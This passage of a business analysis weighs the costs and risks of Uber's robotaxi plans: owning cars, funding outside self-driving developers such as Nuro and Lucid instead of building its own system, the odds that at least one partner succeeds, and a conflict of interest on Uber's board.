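Uber now earns about $1.50 in operating profit on a $20 ride. If each car gave 28 rides a day, depreciation would also be about $1.50 a ride. Uber would have to cover that, along with charging, cleaning and Nuro's fee, from what it saved by not paying a driver. Because depreciation continues when demand falls, a recession would hurt Uber much more if it owned 120,000 cars than it would today.

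Uber plans to bring in outside investors to own many of the cars. That would reduce the debt and depreciation on its books, but the investors will want a return, and probably a guarantee that the cars will get enough rides. If Uber gives one, it keeps much of the risk that Szumski wants it to avoid. Krishnamurthy said in August that the plan would affect Uber's profits and that the company would give figures closer to deployment.

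### Funding others compared with building

Uber has now tried both ways of getting an automated driving system, and they differ less in price than one might expect.

| | Building with ATG | Funding outside developers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $457 million in 2018 and $499 million in 2019, including smaller projects | About $425 million a year in shares of four partners (estimated), plus vehicles and depots |
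| Effect on operating income | Reduced it every quarter | Little until cars enter service |
| Control of the technology | Full | Through contracts, payments and orders |
| Number of systems | One | Several |
| If the work fails | Uber has the staff, equipment and losses | Uber loses its shares in that developer and may have cars without a driver |

The $425 million estimate is the $2.55 billion in announced investments divided by the six years from 2025 to 2031. It leaves out smaller stakes, and Uber may never pay some of the money if its partners miss their targets. By this estimate, Uber is spending about as much per year on other companies as it once spent on ATG, without adjusting for inflation. Shareholders see the two kinds of spending differently because research costs reduce operating income, while buying shares does not.

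A program like ATG would cost far more today if Uber wanted it to succeed. Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. Uber could hardly catch up by spending $500 million a year. With that money, it can instead buy small stakes in several self-driving companies, and if one succeeds, that stake may be worth a lot. An 8% stake in a company worth as much as Waymo would be worth about $10 billion, although Nuro would probably issue more shares before then, which would reduce Uber's percentage.

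#### What Uber gives up in control

When Uber owned ATG, it could decide how the software braked and how many people sat in each test car. It made some of those decisions badly, so losing that control isn't all bad for safety. But the loss weakens Uber's commercial position, because Nuro can raise its fee when the contract allows, offer its best system to a carmaker first, or sell itself to one of Uber's competitors, unless private terms prevent it.

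Uber can protect itself by switching partners, but switching takes time. A different developer would have to fit its own sensors to the Gravity, teach its system how the car steers and brakes, and get new permits in California. Replacing Nuro could easily take more than a year. Replacing Lucid might be somewhat quicker, since Nuro has already adapted its system to two new models in about a year, but Uber would still need a carmaker with enough spare factory capacity to fill the order.

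#### How far the partners spread the risk

If each of four developers has an independent 40% chance of producing a good robotaxi, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, compared with 40% for a single developer. This is the strongest argument for funding several companies, and it would hold even if each were a little worse than ATG.

However, the chances aren't fully independent. One terrible crash could lead regulators to restrict every developer, and several of Uber's partners use Nvidia's computers. If a shared problem has a one-in-five chance of stopping all four, the probability of at least one success falls to 70%, which is still much better than 40%.

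Spreading the work also makes it slower to gather evidence about safety. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover 240 million miles in 600 days. By the earlier rule of thumb, that distance without a death would show that a system was no more dangerous than the average human driver. If the same fleet were divided equally among 12 systems, it would need almost 20 years to show this for each one. Developers also drive elsewhere, so the wait would be shorter for the larger ones. Even so, Uber will have to put some of these cars in service with less evidence about their safety than it could gather for a single system.

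#### What remains when a partner leaves or fails

Owning shares in a self-driving developer gives Uber some compensation if the developer does well without it, but the shares are worth little if the developer collapses. When Waymo left Phoenix, Uber lost the cars but had bought no stake to write off. Uber also has no known stake in Waymo that would gain value if Waymo goes on to beat it. Aurora disappointed Uber as a supplier of robotaxis, but Uber still had Aurora shares to borrow against and sell.

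A partner's collapse is a greater risk to Uber where Uber has also bought the cars. If Nuro stopped supporting its software, Uber would own Gravity SUVs that could no longer drive themselves. Because they have steering wheels, Uber could sell them or rent them to human drivers, but it would lose money on the sensors and computers. If Lucid failed first, the robotaxis would still work, but Uber would have trouble getting parts.

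Khosrowshahi's confidence in Lucid rests partly on Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Lucid's main shareholder. The fund is also a large investor in Uber, which gives it a second reason to support Lucid, and Lucid needs the support. But the fund has a representative on Uber's board, so Uber is buying shares and cars from a company whose main owner helps oversee Uber. If Lucid falls further behind, the board will have to decide whether to invest more money or look for another carmaker, and one of its members will represent an investor that has a great deal to lose if Uber switches.
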